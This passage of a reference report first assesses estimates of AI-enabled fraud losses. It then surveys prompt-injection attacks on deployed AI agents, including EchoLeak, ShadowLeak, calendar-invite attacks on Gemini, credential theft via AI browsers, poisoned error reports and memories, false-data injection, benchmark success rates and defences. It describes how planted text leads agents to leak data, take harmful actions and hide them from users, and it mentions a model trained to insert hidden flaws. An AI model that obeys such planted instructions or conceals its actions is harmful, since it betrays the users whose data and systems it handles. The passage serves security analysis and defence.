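The July update of *The Scam Economy* (2026), by the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America, estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion in 2025, including unreported losses. It assumes that victims report 14% of losses, so it multiplies the $893 million in reported losses by about 7.1. It uses the same multiplier to turn the FBI's total of $20.877 billion into $148.2 billion.

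The 14% is the share of fraud victims who told the police, as reported in *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021), which uses a government survey of about 51,200 American adults. People with larger losses were more likely to report them. Victims who went to the police had lost $3,440 on average, compared with $700 for those who did not. The reported frauds therefore accounted for 45% of the money lost, or $1.46 billion of $3.25 billion. Using 45% instead of 14%, the multiplier would be 2.2 and the estimate for AI-related fraud would be about $2 billion.

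In the March edition, the Consumer Federation of America acknowledges that it applies a reporting rate for incidents to dollar losses, and that victims may report large losses more often. It argues that no established national estimate of the difference between the two rates exists, although the survey it relies on contains the figures needed to calculate one, at least for fraud against individuals. It also calls its estimate a floor, which is hard to defend because its own sensitivity test includes a 20% reporting rate that would reduce the AI figure to about $4.5 billion.

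The $2 billion figure isn't reliable either, because victims who tell the local police don't necessarily complain to the FBI's center. Only about 10% of the victims in Morgan's data told any federal consumer agency, a category that included the center, so the FBI may well hear about much less than 45% of the money lost. The Federation also cites Australia's consumer regulator, which compared the losses reported to its Scamwatch service with data from banks and surveys and estimated that real losses were about eight times higher. That is decent support for a large multiplier in dollars, though it comes from a different country and reporting service.

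Both calculations also assume that victims report AI-related fraud at the same rate as other fraud. Morgan found that rates of reporting to the police varied by type, from about 9% for charity fraud to 37% for fraud that exploited a relationship. The survey found too few cases of investment fraud, which makes up most of the AI-related losses, to give a rate for it. It also excluded fraud against businesses and dates from 2017, before voice cloning was cheap.

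The FBI's AI figure includes a loss only if the victim files a complaint and also mentions AI in it. If victims reported 45% of the money they lost to AI-related fraud, and complaints mentioning AI covered a third of the reported money, the figure would include 15% of losses. The right multiplier would then be 6.7, close to the Federation's but for a different reason. If complaints mentioning AI covered two-thirds of the reported money, the multiplier would be 3.3. No one has measured that share, so the $6.3 billion estimate could be about right only by chance.

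The Consumer Federation of America's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), is less careful than the report, because it states that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". That amount is already included in the $148.2 billion estimate, since the FBI puts the AI label on complaints that it already counts under a crime type. The Federation is suing Meta over scam advertisements and campaigning for new laws, so it has some incentive to prefer a large number, but it publishes enough of its method for others to check.

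### Hong Kong's much smaller count

Hong Kong's police count deepfake scams separately and record very few. The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* gives an official total of three from the start of 2023 to June 2024. The Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026) reports none among the 11,565 technology crimes recorded from January to May 2026.

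Hong Kong's figure differs from the FBI's 22,364 complaints mostly because the two use different definitions. Hong Kong counts scams that the police recorded as involving deepfakes, while the FBI counts any complaint that refers to AI. Hong Kong's method avoids counting every chatbot-written e-mail, but it probably misses more real deepfakes, since the police may have only the victim's memory as evidence.

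Industry figures can give a very different impression. The Hong Kong government described its three cases in reply to a legislator who had cited a study reporting a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in a year. Both figures could be right if the study counted attempts that companies had blocked. But the legislator's question didn't include the numbers behind the increase, which could be as small as a rise from one case to ten.

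A small number of cases can still involve a lot of money. In the first five months of 2024, Hong Kong's online fraud cases rose by less than 1%, but losses rose by 37% to HK$2.2 billion. Lo quotes a police insider who partly attributed the increase to two deepfake scams. The Arup loss of HK$200 million would account for about a third of it. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* reports that the largest fraud in the first nine months of 2025 also used a deepfake, of the victim's acquaintance, and cost HK$145 million. With so few cases, one large fraud may explain a change in deepfake losses from one year to the next.

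### Surveys of fraud victims

Surveys can include people who never complained to anyone, but their results depend heavily on the questions. The Consumer Federation compares its estimate with several surveys, including one by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance and one by IPX1031, a company that handles real estate exchanges.

| Survey | Adults asked | What it counted | Losses in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
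| US Bureau of Justice Statistics, 2017 | 51,200 | Seven types of fraud against individuals who lost money and did not get it back | $3.2 billion |
| IPX1031, 2024 | 2,500 | People who said they had been scammed | $128 billion, by the Federation's calculation |
| Global Anti-Scam Alliance, 2025 | 2,500 | Online and offline scams, with extreme losses capped | $64.8 billion |

The first two totals differ by a factor of 40. Fraud has grown since 2017, but even the losses reported to the FBI grew only about fifteenfold between 2015 and 2024. Most of the difference comes from the number of victims, since the government survey found that 1.25% of adults had been victims in the previous year and IPX1031 found 30%. The government's interviewers asked about specific frauds and excluded people who had simply got their money back, while a general question about scams leaves respondents to decide what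 counts. A few very large answers can also raise the average loss in a small survey, including the $1,600 average here.

The Consumer Federation treats the IPX1031 total as independent support for its own $119 billion estimate for 2024, since the two figures are close. This support is weak because the government survey that supplied the 14% reporting rate found losses of $3.2 billion. All three totals cover scams in general, so none is an estimate of deepfake losses.

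### Deloitte's $40 billion forecast

In 2024 Deloitte, a professional services firm that advises banks on fraud, predicted that generative AI could push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, from $12.3 billion in 2023. Its fraud specialists scored each of the 26 crime types in the FBI's data on how much generative AI might increase it, then assumed growth rates for conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. Deloitte did not survey victims or count deepfakes for the forecast.

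The $40 billion is best read as a forecast for all fraud. The 2023 starting figure is almost the same as the $12.5 billion in losses the FBI recorded that year for all internet crime, and Equipment Finance News' *Under attack* reports that one of the forecast's authors described the starting point as American fraud losses in general. But the text of Deloitte's Korean edition, *생성형AI로 증폭되는 은행업계 딥페이크와 금융사기 위험*, presents both figures as losses from fraud based on generative AI. That would mean AI was behind nearly all internet crime losses in 2023, which is not credible because the FBI could connect only 4.3% of losses with AI two years later.

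Deloitte's forecast has been fairly accurate so far as a forecast of total losses. Growth at its rate of 32% a year would have brought losses to about $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI recorded $20.9 billion. Losses would now have to grow by about 38% a year to reach $40 billion in 2027.

This success is weak evidence that AI caused the growth. Losses reported to the FBI rose by about 44% a year between 2020 and 2023, mostly before criminals had easy access to generative AI. A forecaster could have predicted growth of 32% without considering deepfakes, just by expecting the existing trend to slow a little.

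Deloitte's more specific forecast for e-mail fraud looks much too high. In its aggressive scenario, losses from e-mail fraud using generative AI reach about $11.5 billion in 2027. The FBI recorded $3 billion in losses from all business e-mail compromise in 2025, and complaints mentioning AI accounted for 1% of that. Even if all those frauds had involved AI, losses would have to nearly quadruple in two years to reach Deloitte's figure, and they rose by only 10% in 2025.

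## Researchers' demonstrations against agents in use

Unlike the complaints, researchers' demonstrations do not start with a victim. A researcher finds a way to manipulate an AI product that people already use, usually tests the attack on their own accounts, and tells the maker privately. They publish once the maker has fixed the product or has had time to fix it. Like other staged tests, a demonstration proves only that an attack was possible against the version of the product tested.

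### EchoLeak

The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the e-mails and files they can access. Researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a company's data by sending a single e-mail to one of its employees.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack in which researchers sent an employee an e-mail that looked like ordinary business but contained instructions for Microsoft's Copilot. Nothing happened until the employee asked Copilot about something at work. Copilot then retrieved the e-mail along with internal documents and followed the instructions. Its answer included confidential details in a form that made the employee's software send them to the attacker. Microsoft already filtered for planted instructions and restricted outside links and connections, but the researchers got past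 all of these defenses.

People call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the e-mail or click on anything, but it worked only if the employee used Copilot.

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed it on 11 June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Outsiders can't check this, but Microsoft runs the service and is better placed than its customers to look for signs of the attack.

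The only known thefts of data using EchoLeak were the researchers' own tests, and others had demonstrated similar leaks before. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate the case when they call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from an AI product in use. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison described it as an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products.

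### Willison's three-part condition

Willison coined the terms "prompt injection" and "lethal trifecta", the latter for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. He points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that an agent can leak data without e-mail if it can load an image from a website, because the request for the image can carry the data.

Willison lists 14 earlier cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. The makers fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. This is the easiest repair, because an assistant without access to mail or files would not be much use. But the model can still be misled, so the repair lasts only until someone finds another route. Salesforce, for example, let its agent's interface load images only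 from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired and researchers registered it themselves, as Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. Salesforce has since corrected the list.

### Assistants that read mail and calendars

ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, also met all three parts of the condition. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), hidden text in an e-mail made the agent search a connected Gmail inbox for sensitive data and send it to the attacker's website. The researchers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated tests. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring the user's computer might have seen nothing.

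Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, demonstrated 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants using calendar invitations, e-mails and shared documents. The attacks began when the user asked an ordinary question, such as what meetings were coming up. Some stole e-mails or meeting details. Others deleted calendar events, streamed video of the user, or opened the windows and turned on the boiler in an apartment. The researchers attacked only their own accounts and homes.

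The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk. Their rating combines impact with "likelihood", the average of six scores for how easy an attack is. Suppose a layperson with a laptop can prepare an attack in a day and launch it at any time using only the target's e-mail address, and the target sets it off with a routine question. This attack scores about 2.7 out of 3, or "very likely", even if no criminal has ever tried it. The 73% therefore measures how exposed users were and does not predict how many would be attacked.

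The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links and better detection of injected instructions, and the researchers then lowered their ratings to between very low and medium. Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks working on its products.

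### AI browsers

An ordinary browser stops one website from reading what the user has open on another. An AI browser's agent works across all the user's sites, so a page that misleads the agent can get around this separation. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) compares the result to web flaws that developers spent years learning to prevent.

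In June 2026 the security company LayerX used a malicious page to make six AI browsers and browser plugins copy a user's login credentials and send them to an attacker. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the credentials were in a harmless test file and that none of the six agents objected. In August the agent-security firm Zenity demonstrated attacks on five products, including three that LayerX had also tested: ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension. Since both teams succeeded against these three products, the weakness probably lies in how AI browsers work rather than in one company's mistake. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* reports that asking the user for approval did not reliably stop the attacks. It also states that the research did not confirm widespread exploitation.

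The security company Manifold Security found a weakness in Claude for Chrome. The extension has nine preset tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The Hacker News (2026) reports that another browser extension could start these tasks with a fake click. By default, the user still had to approve the task, but in "Act without asking" mode it ran silently. Manifold classes this as indirect prompt injection, although Anthropic wrote the prompt and the attacker fakes the user's consent.

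### Coding agents

Developers often ask coding agents to fix errors their software has reported. Tenet Security found that outsiders could plant instructions in reports collected by Sentry, a popular error-tracking service, and that agents would carry them out with all the developer's privileges. The attack succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, according to *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026). It worked even when the agents had been told to ignore untrusted data.

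Tenet says it confirmed the weakness against more than 100 real targets, which is closer to field conditions than a test on the researchers' own accounts. It also counted at least 2,388 organisations that could receive a planted report, though the report would do nothing unless a coding agent read it and acted on it.

Adversa AI's *Top Agentic AI security resources* (2026) lists a flaw in Kiro, Amazon's coding tool, that let hidden text on a web page change the tool's settings and run an attacker's program. Amazon fixed it in July 2026. Criminals or pranksters can put such demonstrations to use within weeks, as shown by the attack on Cline, in which a stranger's problem report led an agent to expose publishing credentials.

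### Agents with lasting memory

An ordinary injection usually ends with the conversation, but an agent that keeps notes about its user can carry a planted instruction into later conversations. A paper described in CybersecAsia's *Just a single malicious email can poison your AI agent’s memory* (2026) showed that one e-mail could plant a false memory. In more than half of the tests, the agent saved the attacker's instructions without telling the user, according to The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026). Cisco had earlier poisoned Claude Code's memory so that it gave developers insecure advice, and Anthropic changed the product in response. Microsoft (2026) found a growing number of attempts to use the technique commercially by planting promotional messages in assistants' memories.

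Radware's ZombieAgent attack used ChatGPT's memory and its connections to other services to keep stealing data. OpenAI patched the weakness in December 2025. The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), another AI-generated entry in its monitor, states that thefts had already occurred. This claim is unconfirmed, and the entry may have reported a demonstration as a real loss, as the entry on the three-dollar licence did.

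### Four disclosures in July 2026

Two other disclosures from the same ten days were rather different from the fake click and the false memory, although The Next Web concluded that all four had the same flaw. Researchers at the security company Semgrep spent less than £75 training a freely downloadable model to write code with a hidden security hole. PromptArmor tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to services such as Gmail. It attacked none of them, but found that 931 (37%) changed within six weeks. Dropbox's connector grew from eight tools to 24, including four that can destroy data.

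All four cases involve misplaced trust. The extension accepts a click without checking that a person made it, and the agent relies on a memory without verifying who supplied it. A developer who downloads a model can't inspect what it has learned, and a user who approved a connector in June may have quite different tools connected in August. According to The Next Web, the model behaves properly in all four cases and the fault lies in what surrounds it, but the fault in the Semgrep case is in the model itself.

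Willison's condition fits some of these cases much better than others:

| Demonstration | Private data | Content from an outsider | Way out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes | E-mail | Yes | Company data leaves |
| ShadowLeak | Yes | E-mail | Yes | Inbox data leaves |
| LayerX's browser test | Yes | Web page | Yes | Test credentials leave |
| Gemini and the boiler | Not needed | Invitation or e-mail | Not needed | The heating comes on |
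| False memory | Not needed | E-mail | Not needed | Later answers rely on a falsehood |
| Fake click in Claude for Chrome | Yes | None | Not shown | Claude starts a task that reads mail |
| Semgrep's model | Not needed | Training examples | Not needed | The model writes insecure code |

The condition is about theft, so the boiler demonstration doesn't refute it. But a developer who treats the condition as a complete safety test, and only stops the agent from sending data out, will leave users exposed to sabotage and false information. Memory also makes the condition harder to apply, because an agent can read the attacker's text in one conversation and gain access to private data in another. Checking each conversation separately would miss the combination.

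### How makers respond

Microsoft, Google, Salesforce and Amazon fixed the flaws described above. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts outgoing connections to make it harder for a successful injection to send data out. OpenAI acknowledges that the setting doesn't stop injections from reaching ChatGPT. Willison approves of the design but infers from it that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably protect against a determined attacker.

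Companies did not always fix the weaknesses that researchers reported. After LayerX's browser test, OpenAI fixed Atlas, Perplexity closed the report without acting and three smaller companies did not reply. LayerX said that Anthropic's attempted fix failed. Callahan reports that some makers also declined to patch the weaknesses Zenity found.

Manifold reported the fake click to Anthropic in May 2026, along with a second weakness that could let Claude start work without permission checks. Anthropic closed both reports. It said it was already tracking the cause of the fake click under an earlier report, which remained "open pending a complete fix". It classed the second weakness as merely informative, because only the extension could use the setting involved, for tasks the user had already allowed to run unattended. That decision is defensible, since Manifold agrees that attackers have no direct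 way to reach the setting. Closing the fake click report is harder to defend, because the click still worked in the version current on 14 July, eight releases after Manifold reported it.

Google told one researcher that a data leak in its coding tool Antigravity was "intended behavior". But Google's page for bug hunters lists data theft through prompt injection among the "known issues" the company is working to fix. Reporting these issues earns no reward.

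Leaving protection to users is reasonable up to a point. Willison argues that makers can't protect people who combine tools from different sources, because tools that are safe alone may be dangerous together. The argument is weaker when one company supplies the whole combination, as Microsoft did with Copilot.

### Staged attacks as advertising

Most of these demonstrations come from companies that sell security products. Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* (November 2026) that a browser extension could run code on a user's computer through Claude Dispatch, a feature Anthropic is retiring. The page invites readers to book a product demonstration before it describes the flaw. These companies have an incentive to choose alarming names and the riskiest settings. Manifold rates the severity of the fake click at 7.7 out of 10, or 9.6 if the user has turned off approvals.

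Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that advertise blocking 95% of attacks, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 14 times would succeed at least once about half the time.

The sales motive is a good reason to distrust how a company describes a flaw, but it gives little reason to doubt that the flaw exists. The product's maker can test the claim and would be glad to refute it, so a company that invented a flaw would risk exposure. A maker's confirmation is strong evidence because the admission is embarrassing.

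A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue. EchoLeak's entry, CVE-2025-32711, shows that Microsoft accepted the flaw as real, but an entry alone doesn't show that anyone exploited the flaw or how serious it was. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, although both agreed that an attacker needed no account and no action from the victim.

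The lack of a CVE number is also weak evidence that a flaw is minor or imaginary. The Hacker News found no CVE number for either of Manifold's findings, but it unpacked the extension and saw both weaknesses in the code. Outsiders can't inspect the code of a service that runs on its maker's servers, like Copilot, so once Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, the company's confirmation was the best evidence left that the flaw had existed.

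## Controlled tests of agents and their defences

Unlike a demonstration, which has to work only once, a controlled test repeats attacks under set conditions and counts how many succeed, so researchers can compare models and see whether a defence helps. The results depend heavily on the attacks used, and researchers have measured success rates of under 1% and over 95% for the same model.

### How a test works

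A test needs an agent with tools, a legitimate task, a planted instruction and a rule for deciding whether the attack succeeded. A tester might give an agent a mailbox and ask it to summarise the unread messages, one of which contains an instruction to send the user's calendar to a stranger. A program then checks whether the agent sent the calendar. The tester also runs the task without the planted instruction to check that the agent is useful, because an agent that refused every task would never send the calendar either.

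*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced a benchmark of this kind that researchers still use. It had 97 tasks and 629 security test cases, set in a simulated office, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), it checks results by what changed, such as whether money moved, rather than by another model's opinion. Testers also give the agent the planted tasks as ordinary requests to see whether it can do them, because an agent that tried to obey the attacker but lacked the skill would otherwise look secure.

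The benchmark's creators acknowledged that its attacks were relatively simple, and newer models resist most of them. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran 935 of the benchmark's attacks against an agent built on GPT-5.2, and about two (0.2%) succeeded. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), has longer tasks and includes helpful instructions from third parties, so an agent can't pass by ignoring everything it reads.

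### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A test that uses a fixed list of attacks mostly measures whether a model resists those attacks. Developers can train against a published list, and attackers can use attacks that aren't on it. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation concluded from its own experiments that tests need to be adaptive, because resisting known attacks doesn't protect a system from new ones.

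In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) compared fixed attack e-mails with ones revised after each failure, using an e-mail assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user had asked only for something like a summary, so an attack succeeded if the assistant sent a reply. Fixed e-mails succeeded in 0.67% of cases. A second model, which wrote up to 45 e-mails per scenario and used feedback on each failure to improve the next one, succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios.

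The second model's first e-mail already worked in 61.4% of cases, so persistence was not the main reason. That model had the assistant's standing instructions, as well as guidance on which kinds of false claims to make. Some real attackers could learn as much about a widely sold product, but probably not about a company's private agent.

### The public competition

People are also good at adapting their attacks. In late 2025 the AI security company Gray Swan ran a three-week competition with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Participants controlled only a piece of outside content, such as an e-mail, a code comment or an advertisement, whereas an earlier Gray Swan contest,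 covered in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), also included attacks by the agent's own user.

The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer screen. In most of them, the agent had to do something harmful and hide it from the user. In one, it had to mark an e-mail about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those counted as successes, because the agent also had to conceal the action in its final answer. Users who lose files are not much better off if the agent admits deleting them.

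The rates also include every draft that participants tried, which makes the models look safer than a count by scenario does. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet participants succeeded against it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. That claim is too strong, since the concealment rule and the failed drafts both lower the rates. The figures are more useful for comparing models tested under the same rules.

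The researchers also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on the other models, while those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never succeeded on Opus. A developer who tests a defence only with attacks that worked on a weak model will therefore overestimate it. Of the rerun attacks, 16% worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model is probably more resistant, but nobody had adapted an attack to it.

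According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the competition, most recently in August 2026. It has also started a bug bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them, which should give more realistic results.

### The rates developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI publish prompt-injection rates for their own models. The table combines figures reported by VentureBeat for Claude Opus 4.6, by Digital Applied (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and by TechRepublic in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

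| Model | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, within 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, within 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% |
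| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection | About 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | 3.77% |

Opus 4.8 probably appears worse at coding safely than the older Opus 4.6 because the two tests used different attacks. The results for Opus 4.6 are also hard to interpret, because the model had extended thinking switched on in the screen test, so the tests differed in more than the type of work. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, October 2026), a study of 14 models, addresses this problem by combining adaptive attacks with a method that isolates one variable at a time.

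OpenAI's direct attacks came from GPT-Red, a model it trained to find them. The rate for indirect injection was about 75 times higher than the 0.05% rate for direct attacks. Indirect injection is also the kind a stranger can use against someone else's agent, so the 0.05% figure is of little use for judging the attacks on deployed agents that this reference covers. TechRepublic notes that neither figure is the probability of a breach in real use.

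Outside tests can find much higher failure rates than developers' own tests. In *ENT-IPI Bench*, Cohen and Segal (2026) tested eight models on 147 workplace scenarios for the AI safety company Alice, and every leading model failed in most of them. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's figure of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, since the two tests used different scenarios and attacks. Alice also has a commercial reason to find failures.

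Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Gray Swan's involvement makes this result more persuasive than a score on a test Anthropic designed alone. Both developers have released newer models since these tests, so the rates are somewhat dated.

### From one attempt to many

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

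| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (GPT-5.6 Sol, direct) | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, competition) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect) | 32% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, competition) | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are seldom independent, so these figures are not forecasts. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula gives an attacker a 79% chance of getting past Claude Opus 4.6 within eight attempts. In Anthropic's test, it took 200 attempts to reach that level. The scenarios probably differed in difficulty, with attacks succeeding quickly in some and hardly ever in others.

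In an extreme case, one agent in ten always obeys planted instructions and the other nine never do, so the average success rate is 10%. The formula then predicts near-certain success after 100 attempts on a randomly chosen agent, but the true probability is still 10%, however often the attacker tries. The formula has a similar problem when an attacker sends the same text to a thousand agents that run on the same model, because text that fails on one will probably fail on most.

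The success rate for first attempts underestimates the danger, because an attacker who works out why an attempt failed can do better on the next one. During the competition, successes against several models rose more steeply after participants had made a few thousand attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think participants had found effective strategies and were reusing them.

A published success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. Digital Applied gives a rate of 0.41% for Fable 5 and lists 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% of attempts succeeded, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. The model is far safer if 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which any of the 200 attempts worked.

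### The argument that injection may always work

David C doubts that a complete fix is possible because a language model receives commands and data through the same channel. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that separating the two would not be enough. For example, someone might e-mail an agent to request a travel refund and mention that the head of department has approved it. The approval is information, not an instruction, and an agent that handles refunds needs to know about it. The agent could not do its job if it ignored all such statements, but if it believed them all, it would pay anyone who lied about having approval.

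They build on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it may be passed on. An attacker can make a forbidden action look appropriate by lying about any of these.

The proof compares two situations that look identical to the agent. In one the approval is genuine, and in the other an attacker invented it. Because the agent has the same information in both, it must pay with the same probability, q. It therefore pays the attacker with probability q and refuses the genuine request with probability 1 − q. The probabilities of these two errors add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

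The proof is correct but its scope is narrow. As the paper acknowledges, it doesn't show that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment, and a reliable way to check the approval would remove the problem. The proof also applies to people. The Arup employee could not tell a false finance chief from the real one by watching the video, but a call to a known number might have exposed the fraud.

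The proof also weights both errors equally, although they rarely cost the same. Suppose one refund request in a thousand is fraudulent and costs the company $5,000, while holding a genuine request to check it costs $1. Paying all thousand at once would lose $5,000. Holding them all would cost about $1,000, so the cautious agent is the better choice even though it delays 999 honest people.

The argument is good reason to think that an agent can't be both completely safe and completely autonomous if it has to act on claims it can't check. But a company can require checks for the actions that matter most, so attackers may not always be able to steal something valuable.

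The paper's experiments support this more limited conclusion. The researchers made 4,200 pairs of nearly identical e-mails, with only one e-mail in each pair claiming that the assistant had permission to act. Two filters designed to catch injections scored between 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is chance. A filter trained to spot claims of permission would also flag the true ones.

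The 96.7% success rate can't be generalised to all assistants, because this one had instructions to send e-mails directly when appropriate and not to ask the user first, which removed an obvious safeguard. The result is a good reason not to deploy an assistant with those instructions, but it can't show how well a confirmation step would have worked.

### False data without an instruction

Choi and colleagues studied attacks in which planted text gives an agent false information rather than instructions. The text imitates the way the agent's tools report facts, such as who sent a message, and the model treats it as something the tools have established. The agent then continues the user's task using the false information. In one demonstration, coding agents ran a stranger's command because the planted text made it look like a suggestion from a maintainer of the project. In another, they approved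 a malicious change to a program because the text made it look as if they had already reviewed it.

The idea that data alone can mislead an agent predates Choi and colleagues' attack. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to e-mail a news story from the web. If the story links to a fraudulent site, the agent passes on the untrusted link by doing what the user asked. Choi and colleagues' attack is more serious because it falsifies the information the agent would use to decide what to trust.

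In the same simulated environments, 49.1% of 108 false-data attacks succeeded against the GPT-5.2 agent that had resisted nearly all of the 935 planted instructions. In separate tests on six models, 31% to 43% of attacks using structured records such as e-mails and calendar entries succeeded, as did 33% to 100% of those using web pages. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the format of the agent's data. Attackers can realistically learn this when the agent's code is public, but it is harder when the agent runs on a company's own servers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the weaknesses.

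In principle, false data of this kind should be easier to deal with than an invented approval. A mail system records which account sent a message, and the agent makes the mistake only because its model reads that record alongside the attacker's text. Ordinary software could keep the sender's address separate and check it before the agent acts. If a head of department approved a refund in conversation, there may be no record to check.

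### What the defences achieve and cost

Choi and colleagues tested several defences on the GPT-5.2 agent. Planted instructions succeeded less than 1% of the time with every defence, but also with no added defence, so only the false-data attacks are of much use for comparing the defences.

| Defence | Principle | Main cost | False-data attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | The model learns to give outside text less authority | Can impair other judgements | 49.1% |
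| Filtering inputs | A classifier looks for signs of injection | Misses attacks it wasn't trained to recognise | 50.0% |
| Limiting access | Rules block actions the task doesn't need | Somebody has to write the rules; the agent completed 81.4% of ordinary tasks, down from 86.5% | 22.2% |
| Separation by design (CaMeL, strict mode) | Software tracks where data came from and restricts its use | The agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks | 0% |
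| Asking the user | A person approves risky actions | Takes time and attention | No rate measured |

#### Training and filters

Training a model to resist injection places no burden on the user and probably explains why the old attacks now fail, but it can have side effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared a Llama model with SecAlign-70B, a version that Meta had trained this way. When the user had asked only for something like a summary, the original model replied without permission to 54.0% of the e-mails that falsely claimed authority, and SecAlign replied to 88.2%. The rates for neutral e-mails were nearly as high, so the difference came mainly from SecAlign's greater tendency to send replies, not from the false claims.

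In a separate test with 4,300 human-written injections, neither model followed any, but SecAlign warned the user about only 54.6% of them, compared with 89.8% for the original model. These results come from a single model and training method, so other kinds of training may not have the same effects.

The filter in the table, Meta's Prompt Guard 2, detected about 35% of the 935 planted instructions and none of the 108 false-data attacks. Adaptive attacks have defeated many filters and other defences, including some with a reported attack success rate of zero. A filter can still stop careless attackers, but a company shouldn't give an agent more access because a filter is in place.

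Checking the agent's actions against the user's request worked little better. The checker that Choi and colleagues tested let through 94 of the 108 false-data attacks, because the agent was still taking the kind of action its user had asked for.

#### Separation and access limits

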